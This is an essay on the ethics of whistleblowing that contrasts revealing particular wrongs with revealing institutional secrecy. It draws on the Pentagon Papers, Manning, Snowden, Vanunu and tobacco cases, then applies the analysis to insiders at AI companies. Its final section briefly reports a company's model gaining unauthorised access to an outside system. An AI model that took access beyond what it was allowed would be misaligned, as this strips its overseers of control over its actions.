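Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a top-secret study of American decision-making in Vietnam, thought that secrecy also changes how insiders see themselves. His *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing* grants that fear for their careers keeps most officials quiet, but doubts that this fully explains how rarely anyone talks. Officials earn access to secrets by keeping earlier ones, and they take each new clearance as a sign that people they respect trust them. After enough years, keeping secrets is part of who they are. Ellsberg wrote of this code in a shorter statement, *Secrecy & Whistleblowing*, that "it was in my skin." The longer piece compares the code to the Mafia's *omertà*, except that officials keep silent towards Congress and the public rather than the police.

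A promise to keep a secret well is also a promise to lie, because refusing to answer a question suggests that there is something to hide. Anthony Russo, a close friend of Ellsberg's at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon, asked him whether he knew anyone with access to a certain study. Ellsberg had worked on the study and had it in his office safe, but he said no, and he wrote that the lie came easily.

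People who break an institution's code of secrecy lose their friends as well as their jobs. For at least fifteen years after Ellsberg's trial ended in 1973, all but two or three of his former colleagues refused to be in a room with him. In 1974, a friend of his who taught at Harvard asked the new students how many of them admired what Ellsberg had done, and nearly all raised their hands. When he asked how many would hire Ellsberg, very few did.

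This is one man's account, and he wrote it partly to encourage more people to leak. National security is also an unusual field, because someone who loses a clearance may never work in it again. But Ellsberg thinks the same psychology applies to some degree in every group that demands secrecy, including companies. The METR employee's description of the informal pressure on OpenAI's critics gives his view some support. If he is right, a lack of complaints from insiders is weak evidence that there is nothing to complain about.

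Ellsberg also concludes, much more boldly, that abuse of the secrecy system is so routine that "to a good first approximation, it is the system." He cites William Florence, a Pentagon security expert, who testified that at most 5% of classified material met the official criteria when first classified, and that perhaps 0.5% still did two or three years later. These figures suggest an enormous amount of needless secrecy, but they don't show that much of it hides anything terrible, since most of the needlessly classified material may be dull.

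### Frank speech and outsider truth-telling

Michel Foucault was interested in a speaker's relationship to the truth and to the listener more than in what the speaker reveals. In lectures at Berkeley in 1983, he examined the ancient Greek idea of *parrhesia*, or frank speech, in which a speaker says plainly what they believe to be true, criticises a person with power over them, and does so out of duty and at their own risk. A philosopher who tells a tyrant that his rule is unjust is practising parrhesia, but a grammar teacher who tells children the truth about verbs is not, because the teacher risks nothing.

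Parrhesia, Foucault's ideal of speaking the truth at personal risk, need not reveal anything, since a tyrant who is told he is unjust may already know it. Kokotajlo, who risked his equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI, came closer to this ideal than many whistleblowers do. Accepting such a risk is good evidence that a speaker is sincere but not that they are accurate, and an insider who reveals a hidden practice needs people to believe they are both. The ideal also fits badly with anonymous disclosure, which reduces the speaker's risk without making what they say any less true.

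*For Chelsea Manning, Coming Out and Whistleblowing Were Deeply Linked*, by the political theorist Lida Maxwell, describes an *outsider truth-teller* as someone who refuses to comply with accepted norms about what is public and what is private. This makes it hard for society to hear them as a truth-teller, but their position also lets them tell unsettling truths about both realms. Maxwell's example is Chelsea Manning, the US Army intelligence analyst who leaked military and diplomatic records to WikiLeaks. Manning, a trans woman, served under "Don't ask, don't tell", the policy that allowed gay people into the American forces only if they hid their sexuality. In online chats with the hacker Adrian Lamo, she connected the secrecy the army demanded about her own life with the secrecy it kept about its wars. She wrote that living "such an opaque life" had forced her never to take openness for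 granted.

Maxwell thinks the usual model of the whistleblower excludes this. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate who coined the term in the 1970s, praised whistleblowers for putting their responsibility to society above their loyalty to an organisation. Manning's defenders likewise stressed her moral motives. To present her as selfless, they had to treat her struggles with her gender as a private matter. In Maxwell's view, they unintentionally repeated the injury the army's policy had done her. When *Wired* first published the chats, it similarly left out passages it considered merely personal.

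Maxwell's further criticism in The Yale Review's *Whistleblower, Traitor, Soldier, Queer?* bears more directly on the choice between disclosing a wrong and disclosing secrecy. A whistleblower is like a referee who stops play for a foul so that the game can go on under the same rules. Maxwell thinks this describes Edward Snowden, who objected to a particular wrong, the invasion of privacy. Manning's leaks, by contrast, suggested that war and militarism as such might be corrupt, which enforcing the existing rules would not fix.

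Maxwell is right that a disclosure can call the rules themselves into question. Insiders often reveal institutional secrecy for this purpose, because the concealment may break no rule and they may think there ought to be one. But she explains what such disclosures mean, not when they are justified. She thinks we should neither condemn Manning's act nor easily praise it, and she proposes no limit on how much someone may release to make a point about a whole system. Without a limit, an engineer who thought AI development itself was corrupt could take her account as permission to publish everything.

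### An argument that does not depend on wrongdoing

The case for revealing institutional secrecy can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. People exposed to a serious risk are entitled to judge it.
2. To judge it, they need information that only the institution holds.
3. The institution keeps them from having this information, or from knowing that it is missing.
4. No authorised body will correct this in time.

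Therefore, an insider may reveal the secrecy.

The first premise is easiest to defend when the institution is a government. Pozen points out that a government gets its authority from its citizens, acts in their name and spends their taxes, so they can claim a right to its information simply as citizens. Delmas thinks citizens' ignorance can be objectionable even when the hidden facts involve no wrongdoing. Manning's leaks included a count of the dead in Iraq and Afghanistan. Delmas says there was nothing wrong with keeping a count, but the White House had denied having one.

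A company does not act in the public's name, so people can't claim its records as citizens. But the people whom an AI company might endanger, many of whom have never paid it anything, can make a narrower claim, because it exposes them to a risk that they never agreed to. People who live beside a chemical plant can reasonably ask what is in the tanks, though not what the managers earn. Scheppele developed her theory for private transactions, which shows that a duty to disclose need not come from democracy. The theory doesn't apply directly to the plant's neighbours, who have made no bargain with it, but this hardly seems to weaken their claim, since they, unlike a house buyer, had no deal to refuse. A duty of openness therefore extends to private companies, but it covers only what people need to know about the dangers that a company imposes on them.

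Perhaps people are entitled only to have someone competent judge the risk on their behalf. Few airline passengers want to read the maintenance logs. If a regulator has the information and can act on it, it seems tolerable for the public not to know the details, as long as people know what kind of information the regulator gets. On this view, the first premise still supports telling a regulator what a company hides, but gives much less support to telling everyone.

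The second premise is false if outsiders can find out for themselves. They can test some of a released model's abilities, but they can't look up a company's internal incidents. Even with the information, most people could make little of (c) without an expert to explain it. Ellsberg adds that insiders usually need documents, because officials will deny an unsupported claim and most of the public will believe the officials. This is a problem for insiders who disclose only that a secret exists, because the company can deny a claim more easily when they hand over less.

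The third premise covers both shallow and deep secrets, but they justify different disclosures. If a company announces that it never publishes near misses, outsiders can demand them, distrust the company or lobby for a law. An insider who repeats this announcement adds nothing. To be useful, the insider would have to reveal what happened in the near misses, which requires a stronger justification. Scheppele's exception might provide one when outsiders have almost no chance of finding out. With a deep secret, an insider can do a lot of good just by revealing that it exists.

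The argument then depends largely on the fourth premise. A deep secret tends to make it true, because a legislator cannot demand a document she has never heard of. But for the same reason, telling the legislator may be enough. An insider who claims that no authorised body will act is predicting what these bodies would do if they knew, and needs evidence for this, such as the experience of earlier insiders. Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, hold that disclosure is unjustified when a public organisation has an established internal procedure for dealing with employees' concerns. Ellsberg gave the Pentagon Papers to a Senate committee in 1969 and turned to newspapers only later.

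Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the disclosure might do more damage than the ignorance it removes. Someone has to judge whether it will, and it is not obvious that the insider should.

### Who authorised the leaker?

The political theorist Rahul Sagar makes this objection to people who leak state secrets. As Kumar and Santoro present his argument, leakers have no mandate, because citizens did not elect them to decide what becomes public and no elected official appointed them to do so. A leak subverts the decisions of people who do have that authority, and if it is anonymous, the public can't examine the leaker's motives. Sagar also thinks that leaks damage the loyalty and trust a government needs to function. Finally, leakers have only some of the relevant information, so they may not foresee the consequences of revealing a secret or know what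 constraints faced the people who decided to keep it.

This last point is more of a problem for disclosures of secrecy than of particular wrongs. Boisjoly knew the O-rings at least as well as the managers who overruled him, but an engineer who discovers that a company hides a class of incidents may not know why. A government agency may have asked the company to hide them because reports would show attackers how to cause more.

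Delmas takes the lack of a mandate seriously. She calls government whistleblowing *political vigilantism*, because the whistleblower crosses the boundary the state has drawn around its secrets to challenge how it uses its power. She thinks citizens of a democracy normally have a moral duty to respect that boundary, but that hidden wrongdoing, or hidden policies that the public ought to debate, can outweigh this duty. Like Boot, she wants whistleblowers to try lawful means first where they can, and to take precautions against harm.

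Sagar would ask who decides what the public ought to debate. Delmas replies that people already judge for themselves whether a law is too objectionable to obey, and that responsible officials should sometimes be equally vigilant about secrecy. She adds that past government whistleblowers have mostly responded to gaps in public knowledge that were almost uncontroversial. She thinks the risks from deluded whistleblowers are "next to null" if they follow her other two constraints.

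That is too optimistic. An insider can remove the names of people whom a disclosure would endanger only if they can tell who those people are, so the precautions require some of the knowledge that Sagar says leakers lack. Delmas herself thinks it reasonable to say that Manning and WikiLeaks took too little care with the diplomatic cables, which identified people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence. Past disclosures may also seem nearly uncontroversial partly because of which leaks people remember.

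Delmas has a better answer to the complaint that leaks reduce trust. She thinks trust is valuable only when an institution deserves it, so we shouldn't regret a leak merely because it lowers trust in an untrustworthy government. But she worries that distrust can spread from one agency to others, which is a reason to avoid exposing every minor failing.

Kumar and Santoro defend what they call *political whistleblowing*, the disclosure of classified government information in breach of a non-disclosure obligation. They require the information to be relevant to its audience, true as far as the whistleblower knows, supported by adequate evidence and in the public interest. They also require the right intent, which they test by asking whether the whistleblower expects to lose more than they gain. This test is close to Foucault's idea that risk is a mark of frankness. Oddly, it becomes harder for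 insiders to pass as the law protects them better from retaliation. Kumar and Santoro accept that passing the test can't justify a disclosure by itself.

Kumar and Santoro answer the objection about mandates by saying that a whistleblower appeals to citizens' judgment. The whistleblower supplies evidence, and citizens, who are the ultimate source of democratic authority, can decide what to do about it. Kumar and Santoro also argue that everyone who acts under uncertainty has only partial information, so Sagar's standard would rule out practically every disclosure. They think evidence of a crime or a gross violation of rights can outweigh the gaps in what an insider knows.

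This second reply works much better for particular wrongs than for secrecy. If an insider has proof of torture, it is hard to imagine missing context that could excuse it. But whether concealment is objectionable often depends on the reasons for it, which the insider may not know. Kumar and Santoro's account of the public interest doesn't help much, because it requires the information to reveal an injustice or a violation of people's civil or political rights. An insider who can show only that an institution hides things would first have to argue that hiding them is unjust. Delmas's account is more favorable to such an insider, but she wrote it about governments.

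Their first reply is also incomplete. Once a newspaper has printed a secret, citizens can't decide whether to keep it, because the insider has already made that decision and nobody can reverse it. If the insider reveals only that the secret exists, or the rule under which the institution keeps it, citizens can still decide. This limited disclosure fits Kumar and Santoro's idea of an appeal to citizens much better than publishing the files does.

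The objection about mandates is weaker when the secret belongs to a company, whose managers have no mandate from voters either, but the objection about partial information is just as strong. Before going public about (b), the engineer should therefore try to find out why the company keeps the incidents quiet, if it is safe to ask. A good reason may justify hiding the details of the incidents without justifying a secret rule against reporting them. If the company refuses to explain, it has little basis for objecting later that the engineer lacked context.

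## Cases that test the distinction

The engineer's three facts are easy to tell apart, but real insiders tend to hand over files, and one file can show both an act and the effort to hide it. Three questions help to sort such cases: what the material showed, whether correcting one wrong would have met the insider's purpose, and whether the insider could have made the point with fewer documents. The last question matters because proving a habit of concealment usually takes more documents than proving a single act.

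### The Pentagon Papers

In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, ordered a secret history of American decision-making in Vietnam. It filled 47 volumes. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Pentagon Papers* notes that only fifteen copies were distributed, and that neither McNamara nor Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defense secretary, read it.

Ellsberg began photocopying the study in October 1969. In *Secrecy & Whistleblowing*, he describes it as evidence that four presidents had lied over twenty-three years. Correcting a single lie would not have satisfied him, because he wanted the war to end and wanted Congress and the public to understand how it had gone on so long. He first hoped for hearings that would "get these people under oath," as he recalls in an oral history in the NZ Herald. But he also described the same pages as proof of particular wrongs. When a Harvard law professor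 refused to listen to what sounded like plans for a crime, Ellsberg replied that he had been talking about 7,000 pages of documented crimes.

That exchange comes from *Daniel Ellsberg’s Relations with Neil Sheehan*, an extract from his memoir, which also shows that he knew how to make a smaller disclosure. He let Tony Austin, a New York Times editor who was writing a book, read the volume on the Tonkin Gulf incidents of 1964. He offered the whole study to Charles Mathias, a Republican senator, but Mathias said it was history that concerned the Democrats, and he needed something on Nixon. Ellsberg gave him about five hundred pages of more recent documents instead.

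Either of these might have exposed one administration, but neither could show a pattern that ran through four. Ellsberg wanted a large number of the documents published to show that pattern. He probably didn't need all 7,000 pages, and according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, he held back four volumes about negotiations to avoid interfering with the talks.

Before Ellsberg let the Times reporter Neil Sheehan copy any of the rest of the study, he wanted assurances that the paper meant to publish and would give the story many pages over several days. Sheehan, who lied to him according to The Intercept (2023), secretly copied the study with his wife while Ellsberg was away. UMass Amherst's *Wouldn’t you go to prison to help end this war?* describes how reporters then worked on it for two months in rooms at the New York Hilton while Ellsberg still thought the paper was hesitating. Withholding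 the negotiation volumes from Sheehan was therefore a much better precaution than asking for his word.

The Times began publishing on 13 June 1971. The government won an injunction after three instalments, so Ellsberg sent copies to other newspapers, nineteen in all. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled on 30 June that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban on publication. The ruling did not settle whether Ellsberg was right to give newspapers the study. Justice Douglas, who agreed with the ruling, was reassured that the material was "all history, not future events", with nothing more recent than 1968. The study's age was also the reason Mathias hadn't wanted it.

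Prosecutors charged Ellsberg with twelve felonies carrying up to 115 years in prison, but the judge dismissed the case because of government misconduct, including a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's former psychoanalyst. In *Pentagon Papers*, Ellsberg argues that the crimes Nixon's aides committed against him helped bring the president down, and that Congress cut off funding for combat in the atmosphere this created. If he is right, the disclosure helped end the war largely because of Nixon's reaction, which Ellsberg could not have planned. The disclosure seems to have had less effect on government secrecy. The Freedom of the Press Foundation quotes the Times editor R. W. Apple as saying that the release had no impact on how the government conducts its business, and adds that the public did not get the complete study until 2011.

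### Manning's video and Manning's cables

In *Pfc. Manning's Statement for the Providence Inquiry*, Manning (2013) described to a military court everything she had sent to WikiLeaks. Her releases differ so much that it makes little sense to classify them all as one kind of disclosure.

Chelsea Manning's best-known disclosure is a video of a helicopter attack in Baghdad on 12 July 2007. The crew fired on a group of men that included two Reuters employees, then on a van whose occupants had stopped to help a wounded man. Both employees died, and children in the van were injured. Reuters had requested the video under the Freedom of Information Act. Manning read that the US military's Central Command had told Reuters it could not say when it would consider the request, and that the video might no longer exist. Her colleagues had found it on a shared drive.

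This was a shallow secret, since Reuters knew what to ask for. David Finkel, a journalist, had published a book quoting what Manning took to be the crew's exact words. The video showed one attack by identifiable people, and it's hard to see how she could have shown it without disclosing at least this much. She added the rules of engagement, which viewers would need to judge whether the crew had broken them. She first meant to give everything to Reuters in London, to help it keep its staff safe. By the time WikiLeaks published the video in April 2010, she also hoped the American public would be as alarmed by the crew's conduct as she was.

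Manning can't have read most of the diplomatic cables she released. Delmas puts their number at 250,000, and Manning used a program to download them in the background for nearly two weeks while she did her ordinary work. She selected them by label, taking cables that the State Department had marked for wide distribution on the military's secret network, and she reasoned that publishing these would embarrass the United States without damaging it. Even so, the cables were the only documents she released without being certain they were harmless.

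Selecting documents by label may exclude the most sensitive ones, but not the irrelevant ones. Manning's reason for releasing the cables could not have helped her exclude those either. She had read an argument from after the First World War that the world would be better if states stopped making secret deals, and she thought the cables showed the need for more open diplomacy. No single correction would have made diplomacy more open. A few dozen well-chosen cables could have illustrated the need with far less risk to the people named in them, but someone who objects to closed diplomacy as such can object to withholding any cable.

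In February 2010, Chelsea Manning sent WikiLeaks a single cable, just over two pages long. It had convinced her that two larger European countries were bullying Iceland over its failed banks, and she hoped to right a wrong by releasing it. WikiLeaks published it within hours.

Specific claims are easier to check, but they may still go unchecked, as Manning's most specific disclosure did. Later that month, the Iraqi Federal Police detained fifteen people for printing "anti-Iraqi" literature. Manning had an interpreter read it and learned that it was a scholarly critique of corruption in the prime minister's cabinet. When she told her superiors, they told her to drop the matter and help the police find more printers. Fearing that the police would torture the people they caught, she sent WikiLeaks the report, the photographs and the translation. Her contact there wanted more information to confirm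 the story, and WikiLeaks chose not to publish it.

Delmas treats Manning's complaint to her superiors as a sign that she tried lawful means before leaking, and says she approached the New York Times afterwards. But by Manning's own dates, she telephoned the Washington Post and the Times before she sent WikiLeaks its first documents on 3 February. That was more than three weeks before she received the police report on the printers, which led to her complaint. She was offering the newspapers military logs of daily events in Iraq and Afghanistan, not that report. The complaint therefore does much to justify leaking the report, but almost nothing to justify leaking the cables.

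At Manning's trial, prosecutors argued that the cables had put diplomats' confidential sources at risk and would deter human-rights activists from seeking American help. Delmas records that the court acquitted her of aiding the enemy and convicted her on twenty other counts. In *Pfc. Manning's Unsworn Statement during Sentencing Trial* (2013), she told the court she was sorry that her actions had hurt people. She received thirty-five years. Maxwell recounts in The Yale Review that President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017. These facts don't support a single verdict on everything she released. If she had sent only the video and the file on the printers, she would have made two narrow disclosures of apparent wrongs.

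### Snowden's surveillance files

In June 2013 the Guardian published a secret court order, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required the phone company Verizon to give its customers' call records to the NSA. Three months earlier James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told a Senate hearing that the agency did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. The order was only a few pages long, and anyone who compared it with Clapper's answer could see that the answer was false. Snowden could hardly have shown this by disclosing less.

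But Snowden also gave journalists many thousands of other documents. These showed how many programmes there were and how they fitted together, which the Verizon order could not. Some concerned spying on foreigners, and releasing those is harder to justify on the ground that Americans did not know what their government was doing to them. Snowden let the journalists decide what to print. Delmas thinks this was exemplary, and quotes the Guardian's editor on the exceptional care that his own paper and the others took. The editor was not a neutral judge, but using editors did at least mean that someone screened the documents before publication.

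Maxwell thinks Snowden objected to a particular wrong, but in December 2013 Snowden gave a different account of his purpose. Gellman (2013), in *Snowden*, reports him as saying that he had not wanted to change society, only "to give society a chance to determine if it should change itself". He considered his mission already accomplished because journalists had been able to do their work, although Congress had not yet changed the law. On this account, unlike someone who simply wanted an unlawful programme stopped, he could have been satisfied even if Americans had debated the surveillance and decided to keep it.

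The reforms that followed nonetheless look much like the correction of a particular wrong. Boot lists a district judge's finding that the NSA's data collection was unconstitutional, an appeals court's ruling that its bulk collection of communications records was illegal, and the USA Freedom Act, which reformed the programme. Another judge had upheld the programme. Delmas doesn't think this disagreement weakens the case for Snowden, because she thinks the public should have known about the programme whether or not it was lawful. Her view has a practical advantage for insiders, who have to decide whether to speak before an appeals court rules.

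### Vanunu's photographs

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear research centre near Dimona until 1985. He secretly took about sixty photographs there and brought them to the Sunday Times in London, along with a detailed account of how the plant produced plutonium. The paper had nuclear scientists question him, and on 5 October 1986 it reported that Israel had probably built between 100 and 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had thought. By then Israeli agents had lured Vanunu to Rome and abducted him. An Israeli court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he served his full eighteen-year sentence, more than eleven years of it in solitary confinement.

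Foreign governments already suspected that Israel had the bomb, and Israel publicly refused to confirm or deny it. The bomb was therefore a shallow secret, though the size of the arsenal was a much deeper one. Israel's policy also came close to passing Thompson's test, because the public knew the rule, though not what it protected. Announcing that Israel was hiding something at Dimona would have told people nothing new, so Vanunu had to reveal what was hidden there.

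He probably needed only a handful of photographs to prove that there was a weapons programme. The estimate of its size depended on the production details, which are more troubling to publish because they could interest other would-be bomb-makers.

It is less obvious that Vanunu revealed a wrong. Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it was not breaking that treaty by building nuclear weapons, and people who believe in nuclear deterrence may think it was right to build them. Vanunu opposed the weapons and also thought the public should know about them. An official admission followed by a proper debate would have informed the public but might not have got rid of the weapons. Israel has still not confirmed that it has them, and its parliament did not openly debate the programme until 2000.

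### The Brown and Williamson papers

Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, sorted the internal papers of Brown and Williamson, an American cigarette manufacturer, for use in lawsuits. Over several years he secretly copied about 4,000 pages. In 1994 the papers reached Congress and the press. Someone calling himself "Mr. Butts" also sent a box of them to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. The university put them online the following year, after the company failed to get them back through the courts.

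In a memo of July 1963, the company's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote that "nicotine is addictive". In April 1994 its chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, told a congressional committee that he believed nicotine was not addictive. That memo alone showed that the company's senior lawyer had accepted, thirty years earlier, what its chief executive was now denying.

The remaining pages helped show that this was deliberate. *The Cigarette Papers* (Glantz et al., 1996) traced how the company's lawyers came to manage its scientific research. In a 1985 memo, a lawyer proposed removing research papers he called "deadwood" from the files. Even an honest company might have one lawyer with an unpopular opinion about nicotine, so it takes many more documents to show that lawyers were deciding, year after year, what scientists could safely put in writing.

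Williams is hard to admire without reservation. He had smoked and had undergone heart surgery, and he sought money from the company before the papers became public. He would probably fail Kumar and Santoro's test of intent, since he hoped to profit. But his motive doesn't change the fact that Yeaman wrote the memo, or reduce smokers' interest in reading it.

In 1998 the main cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 American states more than $200 billion over twenty-five years for the costs of smoking. To address the companies' secrecy, the settlement also required them to publish their internal documents, eventually millions of pages. It therefore dealt with the harm and the secrecy separately. Papers already made public had shown both, though they were only one reason for the settlement.

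### Is every justified disclosure about a broken duty?

Someone might accept all this and still think the distinction is an illusion. Keeping quiet is wrong only when one has a duty to speak. If an insider is justified in revealing an institution's silence, then someone in it must have neglected that duty, and a person can be held responsible for such an omission. So every justified disclosure, even one that seems to be about secrecy in general, reveals a particular wrong.

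More of these cases than one might expect involve a breach of a duty to answer someone. Clapper and Sandefur owed Congress truthful answers, and Central Command owed Reuters a proper response to its request. An insider who finds such a breach should usually disclose it first, because outsiders can check it and the insider need not release much else.

The argument is harder to defend when no question, promise or law gave the government a duty to reveal a policy. On Delmas's view, a hidden policy can justify disclosure even if the policy itself is not wrong. A defender of the argument can answer that the government must then have had a duty to reveal it. Perhaps it did, but the only evidence for this duty is that people needed the information. That was already the reason for disclosing the secrecy, so calling the secrecy a broken duty only restates it.

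The breach would also not always be specific. If the government had a duty to tell the public the truth about Vietnam, it is hard to say which official should have said what, and in which of the twenty-three years. The point of requiring an identifiable wrong was to let investigators find out who was responsible and put it right, and describing the whole history as a single omission by the executive branch does not help them do that.

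An insider's disclosure can also come before people recognise a duty to report. Legislators can create such a duty by statute, but they are unlikely to do so for a practice they have never heard of. If no law requires the engineer's company to report the incidents in (b), outsiders would want to debate whether it ought to. It would be odd to require the engineer to settle that question before outsiders could discuss it.

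### Is every disclosure about secrecy?

The opposite argument is that serious wrongs rarely survive exposure. If a wrong persists, secrecy must be protecting it, so an insider who reveals it is really attacking the secrecy. Jubb's definition of whistleblowing encourages this view because it includes concealment. The tobacco case also supports it, since many smokers might have quit, or never started, if they had known what Yeaman knew.

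An insider who gets a wrong corrected should also ask what kept it hidden, because the same thing may hide the next one. For example, if Central Command had sent Reuters the video and apologised, nobody would have learned how it was treating other requests.

But not all wrongs depend on secrecy. The managers who approved Challenger's launch had heard Boisjoly's objections that night and could have stopped it. Before Manning found the military's investigation of an airstrike on the Afghan village of Garani, newspapers around the world had reported that the strike might have killed up to 150 civilians. Obama announced in early 2009 that he would close the prison at Guantánamo Bay, but it was still open when Manning read its files a year later. People in power may know about a wrong and think it is justified, or think the drawbacks of stopping it are too great. More publicity may still change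 their minds.

Even where secrecy is essential to a wrong, the disclosure need not be about the secrecy. Burglars prefer empty houses, but a neighbour who reports a burglary is reporting the theft, not the owners' absence. Treating every disclosure as one about secrecy also leaves out secrets that hide nothing bad. For example, the White House denied having a count of war casualties that the army was keeping, though nobody would have wanted the army to stop counting.

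### Content and purpose

The distinction therefore holds, but it has to be drawn twice, once for what the material shows and once for what the insider, or whoever receives it, means to achieve. The two results often differ. Manning's video shows a single attack, but she came to want a public reckoning with how Americans saw the people of Iraq. Lawyers used the Brown and Williamson papers, which show a long practice of concealment, to hold particular companies liable.

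Some of the placements below are debatable. The table classifies the tobacco papers by how recipients used them, because Williams's purpose is so unclear. Ellsberg wanted to stop a war he thought criminal, which might justify placing the Pentagon Papers one column to the left. They are on the right because he meant to stop the war by letting Congress and the public see the record and decide.

| What the material shows | To get a wrong corrected | To let outsiders judge |
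|---|---|---|
| An identifiable act | Manning's file on the detained printers; her cable on Iceland | Manning's helicopter video |
| A hidden practice or programme | Brown and Williamson papers | Pentagon Papers; Manning's 250,000 cables; Snowden's files; Vanunu's photographs |

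## Whether AI safety failures can be reported as particular wrongs

Merrell Williams had a memo in which a tobacco company's lawyer called nicotine addictive. Employees who think an AI company is endangering people often lack such direct evidence, and some doubt that they have a particular wrong to report.

Some people argue that employees can't report AI safety failures as particular wrongs. Few laws limit how a company may build an advanced model, so a reckless decision may break no rule. The harm employees fear is uncertain and lies in the future, so they can't point to a victim. Companies divide the work among teams, so each employee sees only part of a dangerous project, and the documents that might convince an outsider are confidential. On this view, an employee can only give a general warning or reveal that the company keeps outsiders from judging the danger for themselves. The 2024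 Right to Warn letter relied on much of this argument, which was stronger then than it is now.

### Standards an insider can point to

California, Illinois and New York have passed laws on frontier AI (the most capable models), though New York's does not take effect until January 2027. According to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, the laws variously require companies to publish their safety plans and tests, get independent evaluations or report incidents. An employee who finds that a company has hidden an incident it had to report can accuse it of a particular wrong, namely breaking the law.

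Published safety frameworks can serve a similar purpose where no law applies. If a company promises a test and skips it, as in the engineer's fact (a), the wrong is complete on the day it releases the model. An insider can report it then, just as a fire inspector can report a locked exit before there is a fire. This answers much of the worry about future harm, because when a rule covers procedure, the insider can report that the company skipped a step instead of predicting a harm that may never happen.

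Even an executive's remark may help an insider report a particular wrong. At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026, the council's speaker asked AI companies to quantify the risk of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, declined to give a number. But KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) quotes her as saying that "we" should not train models without an "extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. An employee who knew that OpenAI had trained a model without such a case could report that fact alongside her testimony. This accusation would be weaker than one about a skipped test, because Dwyer did not define a strong case and the company could probably present some memo as one.

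Standards that a company writes for itself have a weakness, which is that the company can rewrite them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, until Anthropic removed it in February 2026. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* lists this change as part of a gap between the company's warnings and its conduct. An employee who saw Anthropic continue development without adequate safeguards could have reported a broken promise in January but not in March, although the danger would have been the same.

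A company can also keep a promise that required little of it. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wants safety frameworks to meet "minimum adequacy standards", which suggests he thinks some existing frameworks are inadequate.

The state laws may not last either. Wiblin reports that Anthropic has privately circulated a draft federal bill that would bar states from imposing such requirements, though the company has said it will rewrite that part. Carson (2026), who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complains in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* that under federal law the public hears of a serious incident only if the company chooses to disclose it. He wants AI companies to have the same kind of reporting duties as airlines and banks. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step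 Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of both companies were themselves still calling for tighter rules on 30 November.

An insider can report a missed test, a broken promise or, in some states, an unreported incident as a particular wrong. But companies still break no rule by building AI systems as fast as possible, which is what frightens many insiders most.

### Divided knowledge and confidential evidence

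Dividing knowledge among teams matters less if somebody has to put it together. On 9 September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January, the fourth such incident it had found. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company then widened its review to about 481 million transcripts. No employee could have read that many, and quite possibly nobody at Anthropic knew about the January incident for months.

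A duty to report incidents makes the company responsible for looking for them. An insider who notices one odd transcript can then ask whether anyone has investigated and reported it, without having to reconstruct the whole incident alone. Carson also wants companies to preserve logs of what their models did in training and testing. An investigator could later use these to find parts of the incident that the insider never saw.

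The need for confidential evidence is a harder problem, though how hard depends on the accusation. An insider needs very little confidential material to prove that a company skipped a promised test, but may need months of managers' messages to show that they habitually ignore warnings. A standard confidentiality agreement will cover all of those messages, so insiders are under the most pressure to leave out specifics when their complaints are already the most general.

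### Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the OpenAI team on long-term risks that Jan Leike co-led. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important algorithms or its models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run a copy. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had shared the memo with colleagues and some of the leadership and, after a serious security incident, with a couple of board members. By his account, OpenAI gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

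OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said the company accused him of leaking because he had sent three outside researchers a document on future safety measures, which he had first checked for sensitive material. He also said the company told him that his memo about security was why it had dismissed him rather than warning him again. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security. The two accounts conflict on whether the memo led to his dismissal, and nothing either side has published resolves this.

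Whatever the reason for his dismissal, Aschenbrenner's memo shows that an insider can report a particular danger without a broken rule or an injured victim. He named a weakness, said what a thief could take, and told people who could order better security, which resembles the procedure De George described. The case also counts against the view that safety-minded insiders always want more openness, because Aschenbrenner's complaint was that OpenAI did not protect its secrets well enough.

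### Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon revealed much less than Aschenbrenner but attracted far more attention. He had worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for about three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

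According to The Next Web, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure on them, but he did not call it fake. He thought that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would have to cut corners later.

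By his own account, Coxon had no particular wrong at Anthropic to disclose. He did not reveal a secret either, since the heads of the leading companies had already said publicly that AI might cause human extinction. Axios called him a whistleblower in its headline, but Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he was "not blowing the whistle" because he had revealed no non-public information. Krietzberg seems right, since Coxon gave a general warning and resigned in protest.

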